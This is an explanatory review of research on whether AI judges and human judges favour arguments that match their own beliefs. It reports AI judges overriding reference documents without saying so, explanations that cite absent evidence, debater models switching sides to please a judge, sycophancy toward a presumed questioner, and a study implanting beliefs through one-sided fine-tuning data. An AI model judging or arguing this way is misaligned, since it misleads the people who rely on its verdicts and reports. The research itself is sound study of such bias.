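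These results measure the agreement gap in verdicts. They don't show which verdicts were correct, since the laws were ambiguous. But most judges and lawyers reached the same answer in each case whichever version they read. Kahan and colleagues attribute this agreement to what the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called "situation sense". Just as an experienced chess player notices the important features of a position, a trained lawyer notices the legally relevant features of a case, and so pays less attention to who the defendants are. The lawyers did about as well as the judges, which suggests that legal training and practice matter more than experience on the bench.

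General reasoning ability is a less convincing explanation. In a separate survey, American state judges averaged 1.23 on a test of cognitive reflection, compared with about 0.65 for the general population. If reflective people are better at defending their group's beliefs, as Kahan had found, judges should have been more biased than the public.

The two cases may have been too easy to reveal much bias in judges. In the police case, between 82% and 95% of lawyers with the relevant values ruled against the officer, depending on which values they held and which version they read. Political preference can have little effect when nearly everyone reaches the same answer. Judges might be more biased in cases that divide the profession evenly, which are often the politically important ones.

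An earlier experiment by Redding and Reppucci supports this concern. They asked judges and law students about research on whether the death penalty deters murder. The students' views on capital punishment affected whether they would admit the research as evidence, but the judges' views did not. However, both groups tended to follow their political values when asked whether the death penalty was constitutional. Kahan and colleagues reply that this question requires a moral judgement as part of the law, so the disagreement is not necessarily bias. This defence is reasonable, but it does not show how fairly judges would assess an argument about abortion or capital punishment outside a narrow legal question.

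### Outside the courtroom

Kahan and colleagues also asked all four groups how serious they considered risks such as global warming and the legalization of marijuana. Here the judges and lawyers divided along cultural lines, much as the public did. The researchers conclude that legal training protects people from bias only when they are doing legal work.

The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is indirect, because participants gave their opinions about the risks but did not evaluate any arguments or evidence about them. Two judges can disagree about global warming and still agree on whether an essay about it is well argued. The experiment shows that judges' prior beliefs are as divided as other people's, which makes their agreement on the legal cases more impressive. It doesn't show whether they would set those beliefs aside when marking an essay or judging a debate on climate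 policy.

### Which of these people an AI judge would replace

Debate.org voters resemble the people whom AI judges replace, such as volunteer moderators and paid raters who compare answers, more closely than viewers of a presidential debate do. Campaigns and pollsters want to know what the viewers themselves thought, so they don't need an AI judge to replace them. Most moderators and raters have no special training in judging an argument's quality separately from its conclusion. The same is true of many human judges in AI debate experiments, including those whom Rahman and colleagues recruited for their beliefs about COVID-19. For these jobs, an AI judge with a moderate bias could easily be less biased than any one person it replaced, though it could still lean further to one side than a group of them with mixed views.

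Nobody has measured tournament judges' political bias well, so a debating society that used a model to judge practice rounds would have no reliable human baseline. Court judges are a demanding baseline for a model used to interpret statutes. If the model's verdict changed by 10 points with the defendants' politics, it would be about half as biased as the public but more biased than the judges appeared to be.

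A person's profession alone doesn't determine which baseline for bias applies. If an AI company hired retired judges to rate answers about climate policy, their near-zero bias on statutes would be a poor guide to how fairly they would rate those answers.

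## Experiments on AI judges whose beliefs are known or implanted

Researchers who study language models can pick claims that nearly every model treats as false, or train a belief into a model, whereas psychologists have to find volunteers who already disagree. Zahraei and colleagues did both. They collected 1,263 claims: 442 pieces of misinformation, 348 harmful claims such as insulting stereotypes, and 473 matters of opinion. They then built 27,756 arguments on both sides of these claims.

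In the simplest test, a model scored the persuasiveness of a one-sentence claim and of its negation, each from 1 to 7. Neither sentence gave any reasons, so any difference between the two scores is an agreement gap. One model gave 1 to the claim that drinking bleach can cure COVID-19 and 6 to the claim that it cannot. It explained the 6 by citing the sentence's "reliance on evidence and scientific consensus", although the sentence contained no evidence.

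### The size of the gap

All 15 models that Zahraei and colleagues tested gave higher average scores to the negations of harmful claims and misinformation than to the originals. The table shows the average gap for ten of the models on harmful claims with the first of four prompts.

| Model | Gap in points |
|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | 2.56 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 2.51 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.86 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1.83 |
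| Gemma 2 27B | 1.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.57 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.51 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.05 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.78 |

The largest gap was 3.4 points out of a possible 6, and came from a version of another model, Tulu 3, on misinformation.

These gaps are about as large as those of strongly opinionated people. The most committed readers in the 2024 experiment by Deans-Browne and colleagues had a gap of 1.95 on a six-point scale, or 39% of the scale's range. The models in the table had gaps of 13% to 43% of the range. The comparison is loose because the people rated real arguments on issues that divide Americans, while the models' topics included drinking bleach, which hardly anyone defends.

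### What instructions changed

At least one of the four prompts told the model to judge the rhetoric regardless of whether it agreed. None of the prompts removed the gap for harmful claims or misinformation. Zahraei and colleagues also report that instructions of this kind made the gap larger in 35% to 43% of conditions. An instruction with no effect would make the gap look larger about half the time by chance, so the safer conclusion is that the instructions did little.

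Zahraei and colleagues then examined the explanations that eight models gave when they scored a bare assertion 5 or higher. In 1% of cases, the model cited specific studies that the assertion did not mention. In 11%, it appealed vaguely to experts or scientific consensus. In the remaining 88%, it noted that the assertion lacked evidence and gave a high score anyway. For example, one model gave a score of 6 to the claim that nobody can tell a person's sexual orientation from how they look or act. It acknowledged the lack of evidence but called the claim a "generally accepted truth".

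If these explanations are accurate, the models had already detected the missing evidence, so pointing it out would not help. But a model's explanation does not always describe what produced its score. The vague word "persuasive" may also partly explain the gap, because a model that predicts readers' reactions could reasonably give the true claim a high score. The prompt about rhetoric should have ruled out this interpretation, yet the gap remained.

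### Essays, debates and reference documents

Zahraei and colleagues tested seven models on tasks more realistic than judging one-sentence claims, using 100 pieces of misinformation and 100 harmful stereotypes. In one task, the models graded well-written essays that had the same structure but opposite conclusions. In another, they scored two debaters, one of whom defended the true side, on speeches that had the same structure. The researchers swapped the order of the speeches to rule out a preference for the first or second speaker.

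They also had models check claims against authoritative documents that supported them, and counted how often a model overrode the document because the claim contradicted what the model had learned in training. The next table compares four models across the tasks. The first three columns show gaps in points for harmful claims, and the last shows how often the model overrode the document on misinformation.

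| Model | Bare claims | Essays | Debates | Document overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.86 | 3.40 | 2.22 | 90% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.57 | 2.76 | 2.05 | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.68 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 89% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1.83 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 19% |

The four models had similar gaps on bare claims but very different ones on essays, so a school that chose a model by its gap on bare claims would learn little about how fairly it grades essays. Llama 3.1 8B graded the essays almost evenly but overrode the document nearly every time. Small changes to the task also affect the gap. When Zahraei and colleagues asked for explicit reasoning, OLMo's gap in the debates rose from 0.36 to 2.86 points, and its reasoning referred to the facts rather than the structure of the speeches.

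The document task resembles marking with an answer key. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Judging Against the Reference* by giving AI judges a reference answer to grade against. The judges' scores became unreliable when the reference answer conflicted with the model's existing knowledge. A teacher might also ignore a plainly wrong answer key, but a judge that does so without reporting it is no longer applying the marking guide it received.

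### Whether the models are rewarding truth

The negation of a piece of misinformation is usually true, so a judge that rewards truth would produce the same gaps as one that rewards agreement with its own beliefs. This objection is stronger for essays than for bare claims, because an essay in favour of drinking bleach must contain a false premise or a faulty inference, and a good examiner would mark it down for that.

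Zahraei and colleagues answered it with their invented person, Dr Soriel Anvik. They first had OLMo 3 7B rate sentences and longer arguments about him. Then they trained one copy of the model on 1,002 documents praising him and had it rate the same material. Its score for "Soriel Anvik is honest" rose from 1 to 6, and its score for a strong argument against him about a hateful speech fell from 7 to 1. They trained another copy on 836 documents criticizing him. This copy's score for the claim that he is a criminal rose from 1 to 7, and its score for the claim that he is compassionate fell from 7 to 1.

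These examples are among the most dramatic. On average, the copy trained on praise raised its scores for favourable claims by about 1.2 points and lowered its scores for strong criticisms by about 1.1. The copy trained on criticism raised unfavourable claims by about 1.3 points and lowered favourable ones by about 1.7. Because both copies started from the same model, the original scores cancel out, and the agreement gap between the two copies is roughly

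gap = ½ [(1.2 + 1.1) − (−1.7 − 1.3)] = 2.65

points. This is only an approximation, because the four averages come from different prompts and kinds of argument.

The scores before training were also strange. The model had no information about Anvik, yet it gave 7 to the claim that he is compassionate and 1 to the claim that he is honest. The prompts may have differed, but a judge of persuasiveness should have given both a low score. Scores at either end of the scale can move in only one direction, so some of the six-point swings probably reflect erratic ratings before training, which makes the averages a better guide.

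Even so, the experiment answers an important part of the objection. There are no facts about Anvik, so only the training documents can explain why the two copies moved in opposite directions. A model gives higher ratings to arguments that agree with what it has learned, whether or not what it learned is true.

The models may still have been right to prefer the true claim about bleach. A model can recognize the truth only through what it has learned, so when its training was accurate, rewarding agreement with its beliefs gives the same scores as rewarding truth. The scores differ when the training was wrong or when people reasonably disagree. All the gaps reported above concern harmful claims and misinformation, where this seldom happens. The 473 matters of opinion are much closer to the topics on which psychologists test people, and "the model is just tracking the truth" is a weak defence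 of bias on those.

### From an invented person to ordinary training

The training on Anvik was far more intense than a model usually receives on any one subject. The copy trained on praise went through its documents 40 times and the copy trained on criticism 500 times, although the effect was already there after 100. Neither copy's documents included the opposing view. Ordinary training uses most texts only a few times, and the texts about a well-known person or policy disagree with each other. The experiment therefore shows that one-sided training can bias a judge, but not how much bias ordinary training produces.

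Some commercial uses resemble the experiment more closely. Zahraei and colleagues warn that further training a model on documents praising a company could make it rate arguments for that company more highly, and that standard tests of the model's abilities would not reveal this bias.

Their best evidence on ordinary training comes from comparing three versions of Tulu 3, which its developers released after successive training stages. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The second was direct preference optimization, a form of preference training that makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely. The third was reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. The table shows the gap in points, averaged over the four prompts.

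| After which stage | Harmful claims | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.88 | 2.43 |
| Preference optimization | 2.40 | 3.24 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.41 | 3.17 |

Most of the gap was present after the first stage, supervised fine-tuning. Preference optimization increased it by about 30%, and reinforcement learning hardly changed it. The increase fits the worry that preference training passes on the opinions of whoever chose the preferred answers, but other things also changed between the stages. Zahraei and colleagues attribute the bias to the data rather than the training method because it persists through all three stages. Their argument is weak because each stage changed both the data and the method. The comparison also has no measurement from before supervised fine-tuning, so it can't show how much of the gap came from the original training text.

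Zahraei and colleagues also examined whether some biases come from the data that developers use to make models safer. One dataset, WildJailbreak, contains 42 claims of White superiority for the model to refuse and no claims of Black superiority. The researchers argue that imbalances like this predict how models rate claims about different groups. The pattern is suggestive, but removing the data and retraining the model would better test whether the data causes the biases.

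Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, identified the training examples that seemed responsible for several traits that OLMo models acquire during supervised fine-tuning, including a liberal lean. When they removed those examples and retrained the model, the lean barely changed. Anvik's reputation came from a known set of documents, but a model's political views may come from so many texts that no small set is responsible. If so, developers will find an ordinary bias much harder to trace than an implanted one.

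### The human ratings

Zahraei and colleagues contrast the models with human raters, who gave both claims about bleach 1 out of 7. Taken at face value, these ratings suggest that people had no agreement gap on material where every model had a large one. However, the researchers do not state on their project website how many people rated the claims or how many claims each person rated, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error.

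The result is also hard to reconcile with the agreement gaps that Edwards and Smith found for single-premise arguments and Yousefi and colleagues found for arguments about immigration. The most likely explanation is that a bare assertion leaves little room for bias, because someone who follows the instructions will give it the lowest score whether or not they agree with it. People seem to show bias mainly by looking for flaws in an argument's reasons, and these sentences, unlike Edwards and Smith's arguments, give no reasons.

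The raters may also have been unusual. Researchers and trained annotators would immediately recognize a bare assertion that online volunteers might miss. Anyone who knows the study is about bias has good reason to give the two sentences the same score.

The human ratings confirm that a reader can give both sentences the same score, so the task itself doesn't force the gap in the models' scores. But the ratings don't show that people would mark essays on immigration more fairly than the models. Testing that would require people and models to rate arguments that give real reasons, on issues that divide the raters.

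### Valid arguments with false conclusions

Logic problems also avoid the objection about truth. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) tested ten models on 1,280 of them in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*. One example is "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; therefore some dogs are cats." The conclusion is absurd, but it follows from the premises.

Qwen2.5 32B, answering without written reasoning, judged valid arguments correctly 100% of the time when the conclusion was true and 60.9% of the time when it was false. For invalid arguments, it was right 98.0% of the time when the conclusion was false and 67.5% when it was true. Bertolazzi and colleagues average the two differences:

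½ [(100 − 60.9) + (98.0 − 67.5)] ≈ 34.8 percentage points

This is belief bias, and it makes the model less accurate. The gaps in persuasiveness scores could not show this loss of accuracy. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reports that people and earlier models both judged such arguments more accurately when the content supported the logically correct answer.

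When Bertolazzi and colleagues had Qwen2.5 32B reason step by step before answering, the effect fell to 9.6 points. For Qwen3 14B, it fell from 21.3 points to 1.4. But when Zahraei and colleagues asked for reasoning, bias increased in 40% of their conditions. The difference between the tasks may explain this. A model can follow a procedure to check whether a conclusion follows from two premises, and writing out the steps keeps it to that procedure. Judging persuasiveness has no such procedure, so a model that writes out its reasoning has more opportunity to bring in the facts.

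Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the source of the bias inside the models. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. They averaged the activations from cases where the model was about to answer "valid" and subtracted the average for "invalid". The difference is a direction along which the model's verdict changes. They found a similar direction for "true" and "false" by having the model judge the conclusions alone.

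In the two models the researchers studied most closely, the directions for validity and truth overlapped considerably. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.48 and 0.64. As a check, the researchers compared the validity direction with directions for two unrelated judgements, such as whether a request is harmful, and found similarities between −0.17 and 0.13. They then added the truth direction to the activations while the model was judging validity, which flipped many of its verdicts when done at some of the later stages of processing. Across the ten models, those with more overlap tended to show more belief bias.

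This is the most direct evidence that what a model takes to be true can affect its judgement of an argument. But step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced the bias while leaving the overlap about the same, so the overlap does not by itself determine how biased the final answer will be. Bertolazzi and colleagues can only guess that the overlap exists because most valid arguments in training text also have true premises, so a model rarely has to distinguish validity from truth.

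We don't yet know whether the same thing happens when a model scores essays. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) used similar methods on AI judges that score answers from 1 to 10. They found directions that raised or lowered the scores, but these were for seven surface features, such as the length of an answer or a note about what other reviewers thought, and did not include agreement with the judge's own beliefs.

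### AI debaters with opinions of their own

AI debaters, like AI judges, have learned opinions. Irving and colleagues' proposal for AI debate depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute, but a debater who defends a false claim in good faith isn't lying. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models debate better when they argue for the side they already favour.

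The researchers started with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. To find each model's stance, they asked it every question five times and then asked again in different words. They dropped any question on which a model was inconsistent, which left 145. Four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, then debated each other, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. In one format, the debaters wrote their speeches at the same time, each model argued both sides of every question, and the judge read the speeches in both orders.

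All four models won more often when they defended their own stance. But when Carro and colleagues had another model, GPT-5, compare single arguments by the same debater, it preferred those that went against the debater's stance and rated them clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues call this a paradox, and suggest that arguing against one's beliefs takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as lying does in people. They acknowledge that this explanation may not apply to AI systems.

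The judge's own opinions could explain the result more simply. Models trained on similar text often share opinions, so the judge is likely to favour the same side as the debater. If Haiku voted for positions it already held, debaters would win more often when defending their own views, even with worse arguments. Haiku was instructed to be objective, but similar instructions had little effect in Zahraei and colleagues' experiments.

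Carro and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. Haiku gave 24 verdicts on each question in this format, and 84.5% of them favored the side it chose most often on that question, whichever model was defending it. A judge that tossed a coin would average about 58%. In consultancy, with eight verdicts per question, the figure was 77.7%, compared with about 64% for a coin. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior beliefs probably played a substantial role. But some of the consistency must come from certain positions being easier to defend. Any sensible judge, for example, would keep choosing the same side in a dilemma about whether to break a minor promise to save a life.

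To separate these explanations, researchers would have to measure the judge's stance first and then look at questions where the judge and the debater disagree. If debaters still won more often when arguing their own stance, the advantage would come from the debaters rather than the judge. Carro and colleagues recommend measuring judges' beliefs in future work. Their experiment is weak evidence that honest debaters have an advantage, and it gives some reason to suspect that AI judges in debates favour the side they already agree with.

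The debaters also adapted to the judge. In another part of the experiment, Carro and colleagues told the debater that the judge was likely to hold the view opposite to its own, then let it choose which side to defend. The models often switched to the judge's supposed opinion, and did this much less often without the description. They had not been trained to win debates, and training that rewarded winning would presumably strengthen this tendency.

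### Newer models

Most of the models Zahraei and colleagues tested are small, old or both, but their results give little reason to expect better models to be fairer. Gemma 2 had almost the same gap at 27 billion parameters as at 9 billion, and Qwen2.5 had a larger gap at 32 billion than at 7 billion. DeepSeek v3.2, which is much larger than most of the others, had one of the largest gaps.

No published study appears to have repeated the test of bare claims on the leading models of late 2026. Recent experiments measured related biases and found large differences between models. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested models that can search for information and found a confirmation bias effect of 42 to 44 percentage points in two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but close to zero in Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. A recent release date is therefore weak evidence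 about whether a model has this bias. The result for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 is encouraging but indirect, because a model that searches for evidence fairly might still score a finished essay unfairly.

*DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark of how models revise conclusions given new evidence, found confirmation bias in nearly every model tested. GPT-5 mini recognized that evidence weakened a conclusion in 95.4% of cases but gave the right revised answer in only 20.3%. The models that noted a claim's lack of evidence and then gave it a 6 showed a similar gap. Extended reasoning suppressed the bias in Qwen3 32B, as it did in the logic problems.

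Newer judges can also have the opposite fault of giving up a correct verdict too easily. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) studied AI judges that can run code and inspect files to decide whether another AI system has completed a task. In one case, the task was to move a database, and the judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived and gave a score of 0.99. When the researchers added a false note that a domain expert had already found the work incomplete, the judge again confirmed the 200 rows but lowered its score to 0.70 and failed the work.

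Brown and colleagues tested four judges, including Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, on five sets of tasks with known answers. Adding a note questioning the work reversed up to 40% of the verdicts a judge otherwise got right. In about 70% of their reversals, the two Anthropic models had investigated and reached the correct conclusion before deferring to the note. Notes stating that the work was faulty had much more influence than notes that only asked the judge to check it, and notes using "definitely" had more influence than notes using "might".

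This is deference to a cue, not myside bias, but the two are easy to confuse. A model may fail a good essay on immigration because the essay conflicts with the model's own view, or because the prompt includes a remark about what the teacher expects.

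## Political lean, author labels and assigned personas in AI judges

An AI judge might mark a conservative essay down for several reasons. The model may favour the left whatever else the prompt contains. The prompt may identify the essay's author, and the model may give a lower mark because of who wrote it. Or the prompt may give the model a persona, such as a loyal Democrat, and the model may imitate how a Democrat would mark. Only the first reason is a political lean of the model's own. Studies of that lean estimate net lean, whereas studies of personas come closer to measuring an agreement gap.

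### Questionnaires

Most research on the politics of language models uses opinion questionnaires. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) gave models the Political Compass, which places people on an economic and a social axis. All of them scored as economically left-wing and socially libertarian, with little variation between them. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) measured how much emphasis eight models gave each argument in open-ended answers on 28 contested topics, and found the same lean. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly see a left-wing slant in some of the most popular models.

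A model's answers to a political questionnaire may not predict its decisions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) gave 66 models 75 policy questions and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament. The models agreed most with the left and least with the right. Nine leading models then voted on 48 real Swiss referendums, and most of this lean disappeared. Two of the nine voted No on 83% to 94% of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones, which Barmettler attributes to an aversion to change. A judge with that habit might mark down any essay calling for reform, whether it came from the left or the right.

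The answers also depend on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models gave the answer Democrats prefer 75% of the time by default. This rose to 87% when the prompt presented the questioner as a progressive Democrat and fell to 19% when it presented the questioner as a conservative Republican. The researchers conclude that the default lean is partly sycophancy towards a questioner the models assume is left-wing.

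They also report that the models with the strongest default lean moved furthest to the right when the questioner was described as a Republican, with a correlation of .80. This is less convincing, because there were only six models and a model that starts further left has further to move to reach the same position. Still, a model with a fixed opinion would not drop from 75% to 19% because of a description of the questioner. If a teacher's politics are visible in a marking prompt, they could affect the marks in the same way.

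### Placing a text and marking it

*PoliticsBench* comes closer to judging, because its three AI judges scored texts they had not written. They placed the balanced control text 15.5 points to the left, but part of this score may come from the formula. The judges rated each text from 0 to 20 on ten traits, five counted as left-wing and five as right-wing. *PoliticsBench* then subtracted 10 from each rating, multiplied by a weight and added up the results.

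One of the left-wing traits is "nuanced pragmatism", with a weight of 0.875, and one of the right-wing traits is "moral certainty", with a weight of −1. A text that carefully weighs both sides should score high on the first and low on the second. If a judge rated it 17 for pragmatism and 5 for certainty (both numbers are invented), these two traits alone would contribute

0.875 × (17 − 10) − 1 × (5 − 10) ≈ 11.1

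points to the left, even if the text favoured neither party. The one-sided control texts point slightly in the other direction. They scored 50.1 and −62.3, so if they were equally extreme, the judges placed the pair about 6 points too far to the right. With one text of each kind, the calibration is weak evidence of a lean in either direction.

The agreement between the judges is more informative, because *PoliticsBench* chose them for their different politics. When the models took part in the role-play themselves, Grok averaged −7.8 and the other seven averaged between 25 and 39. Grok still agreed closely with the other two judges about where other models' answers belonged. Similarly, in *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026), four models with different reported leans, including Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek-v3.1, matched human labels of partisan content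 about as well as GPT-4o did. A model's own opinions therefore seem to have little effect on whether it recognizes a text as left-wing or right-wing.

AI judges do not always agree that closely with people. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), three AI judges and three human volunteers placed 100 responses on a seven-point scale from left to right, and the AI judges' average scores correlated with the volunteers' at .626. The researchers had deliberately picked the kind of response on which the AI judges agreed least. But even a perfect correlation would not rule out a lean, because the correlation would stay the same if the AI judges placed every text one point further left.

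A judge may also identify a text's political lean correctly and still grade it unfairly, for example by underrating an essay it recognizes as conservative. *PoliticsBench* and the television study don't test for this.

### Which side gets the higher score

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) tested whether reward models, which imitate human ratings during preference training, score left-wing or right-wing statements higher when the two are matched. Nearly all of them scored the left-wing statements higher overall, as did reward models that the researchers had trained to score truthful statements highly. But the lean depended on the topic, with left-wing statements scoring higher on climate, energy and labour unions, and right-wing ones scoring higher on taxes. These models are now old, and the statements were bare opinions, so the results may be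 a poor guide to how a current model would mark a reasoned essay.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) asked 32 models to choose a side in 1,749 cases that the US Supreme Court decided between 2006 and 2026, then placed the models and the justices on one scale according to their votes. Every model was to the left of Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Anthony Kennedy. This need not be a strong lean, because Roberts and Kennedy are moderate conservatives on this scale, and three other Republican appointees are closer to the centre. A model to the left of Roberts could still be near the middle of the court. The models' training data may also have included text about many of these rulings.

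A judge can favour a party without reacting to its politics. For *Navigating the Ocean of Biases* (2023), Jenny, Billeter and colleagues had ChatGPT score speakers in 150 excerpts from American presidential debates. The link between a speaker's party and score varied considerably with the definition of a good score. When the researchers mapped how ChatGPT's ratings depended on each other, party had no direct connection to the score. They suggest that the parties' scores differ at least partly because ChatGPT judges arguments mainly by formal structure, which one party's speakers may use more. The map is based on correlations, so it can't establish what caused the scores. A party whose speakers lose points for their style is still at a disadvantage, particularly if voters give structure less weight than ChatGPT does.

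Models that avoid giving opinions may still take sides as judges. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, gave five models questions that people disagree about. The models often chose "debatable" when it was an option for a direct answer. When they compared two opposing arguments and could declare a tie, the share of neutral verdicts on controversial questions was 79 to 96 percentage points lower than in their direct answers. It was 46 to 68 points lower when they scored each argument separately.

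This is not necessarily bias, since one argument may have been better. Radharapu and colleagues also varied which models debated and which judged. GPT-4o declared a tie in 33% to 40% of debates and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 8% to 11%, whichever models were debating. The researchers take this as a sign that a judge keeps its own stance regardless of the debate. But tie rates only show how readily a judge names a winner. The researchers didn't measure whether the winners were more often on the left or the right.

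### The companies' own tests

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a test of whether their models treat political sides equally. Both tests use an AI judge to assess what a model writes.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that gave AI models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as one request to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policy and one to argue for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 assessed whether the two answers in each pair were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The table shows how even-handed Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated each model.

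| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

These scores measure how often a model treats the sides unequally, but not which side it favours. A model that wrote better left-wing essays half the time and better right-wing essays the other half would score badly despite having no net lean.

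To check the grader, Anthropic repeated part of the test with other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94% of pairs and with GPT-5 on 92%. Human graders had agreed on only 85% in a similar evaluation. The 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because most pairs were even-handed. The six models' scores average about 90%. Two graders who each called a random 90% of pairs even-handed would agree with probability

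0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

so 92% covers a little over half of the distance between chance and perfect agreement. (A kappa of about 0.56, if GPT-5 passed as many pairs as Claude did.)

The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite but never made the requested argument, or in which one side's case was clearly more persuasive. Claude failed such pairs. Myside bias could affect these verdicts because a grader has to judge the relative strength of two political arguments. A grader biased toward left-wing arguments would fail some equal pairs and pass some in which the right-wing essay was better. Agreement with another AI grader would not reveal this bias if both had the same lean. Anthropic gives no figure for how often Claude's verdicts matched people's.

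OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking scored each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), checking for faults such as one-sided coverage or political opinions in the model's own voice. Scores were low, at worst 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, the older models, and about 30% lower for the GPT-5 models. Emotionally charged liberal questions reduced the answers' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

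OpenAI checked the grader against model answers written to meet its own standard of objectivity, and even these didn't score zero. OpenAI gives no figure for agreement with human graders either. People helped design both tests, but neither company has shown that conservatives and liberals would accept its grader's verdicts.

There is little sign that graders favour their own developers' models. In Anthropic's test, Claude rated Gemini and Grok slightly above itself. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), a test of even-handedness in several languages, Gemini was 0.45 percentage points harsher on its own answers than two other judges were.

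Random variation is a bigger problem, since any two long answers differ somewhat. *Poli-Bias* measured this by including pairs of fictional countries and pairs with no recent conflict. On its 15-point scale, the seven models treated countries in tension or conflict 0.50 to 2.11 points more unequally than these controls. It also found noticeable differences between answers when it reworded only the opening sentence of the prompt. Neither company reports a comparable baseline, so some of the unevenness they found may be unrelated to politics.

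### Author labels

A fair judge should give a text the same score whoever wrote it. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and a Mistral model do this. Each model wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 contested topics, 4,800 in total. All four models then rated how much they agreed with every statement under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no author, and the others attributed the statement to a person, to a person from France, China or the United States, to an unnamed language model, or to one of the four models by name.

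Without a label, average agreement was above 90% for nearly every combination of judge and writer. The label "a person from China" lowered it in all four models. Across all topics the largest fall was 6.18 percentage points, in DeepSeek, which is itself a Chinese model. The falls were larger on international politics, which covered Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza:

| Judge | Fall in agreement, in points |
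|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 24.43 |
| Grok 2 | 14.22 |
| Mistral | 4.51 (not statistically significant) |
| o3-mini | 2.64 |

In one case, DeepSeek gave 85% to a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence when the author was described as "a person", and 0% when the author was described as "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2's score for a statement supporting universal public healthcare similarly fell from 95% to 0% when the author was described as American, because the proposal did not match the American system.

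Germani and Spitale argue that this happens because the model guesses what someone from that country would think and judges the text by that standard, not because it is hostile to the nationality. The two explanations fit this reading well. A good test would be to attribute a statement of Beijing's official position to a Chinese author and see whether its rating rises, but the texts mostly expressed the four models' own views. Naming an AI as the author had much smaller effects, all under one point for the general label "LLM".

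The models rated their agreement with an argument, not its quality, and a judge with a marking guide might show a smaller effect. If the effect also occurs in grading, a Chinese student who defends Taiwan's independence would lose marks for holding an unexpected opinion.

People rate the same reason lower when it is labeled as coming from the other party. In experiments that vary the source, the average bias is roughly half a standard deviation. Perceived political bias can also make an AI less persuasive. DiGiuseppe (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 people talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. The conversation was 28% less persuasive for people who got a short message saying that the model was biased against their party than for people who got a neutral message.

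These numbers and the models' falls in agreement are on different scales, so comparing them doesn't show whether people or models react more strongly to labels. The effects do differ in direction, though. Democrats and Republicans each mark down authors from the other party, so the penalties partly cancel on a mixed panel. The label "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models, so replacing one model with another would reduce the penalty without reversing it.

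### Partisan personas

Unlike most people, a model without a persona has no side before an experiment begins, and this changes how it responds to party cues. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four American experiments, originally run on 8,558 people, on ten models without personas. In one of the original experiments, people followed their party's position more closely if they expected to have to justify their party affiliation. In another, Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about the strength of arguments on oil drilling and immigration only after reading that the parties were far apart on the issue.

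The models did not reproduce these patterns. Pate and colleagues compared how the experimental conditions ranked in people and in models using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the rankings are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. The models' average tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.42, and the highest came from a model with usable results in only one experiment. For ratings of argument strength, the models matched the direction of the human effects no more than half the time. Several models gave too few answers to analyse, including Claude 4.5 Haiku, which did so in all four experiments.

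These models may still be biased. A model that belongs to no party has nothing to justify when a prompt mentions its party affiliation, but it could lean left in every condition. The comparison would not detect this because it measures only changes between conditions.

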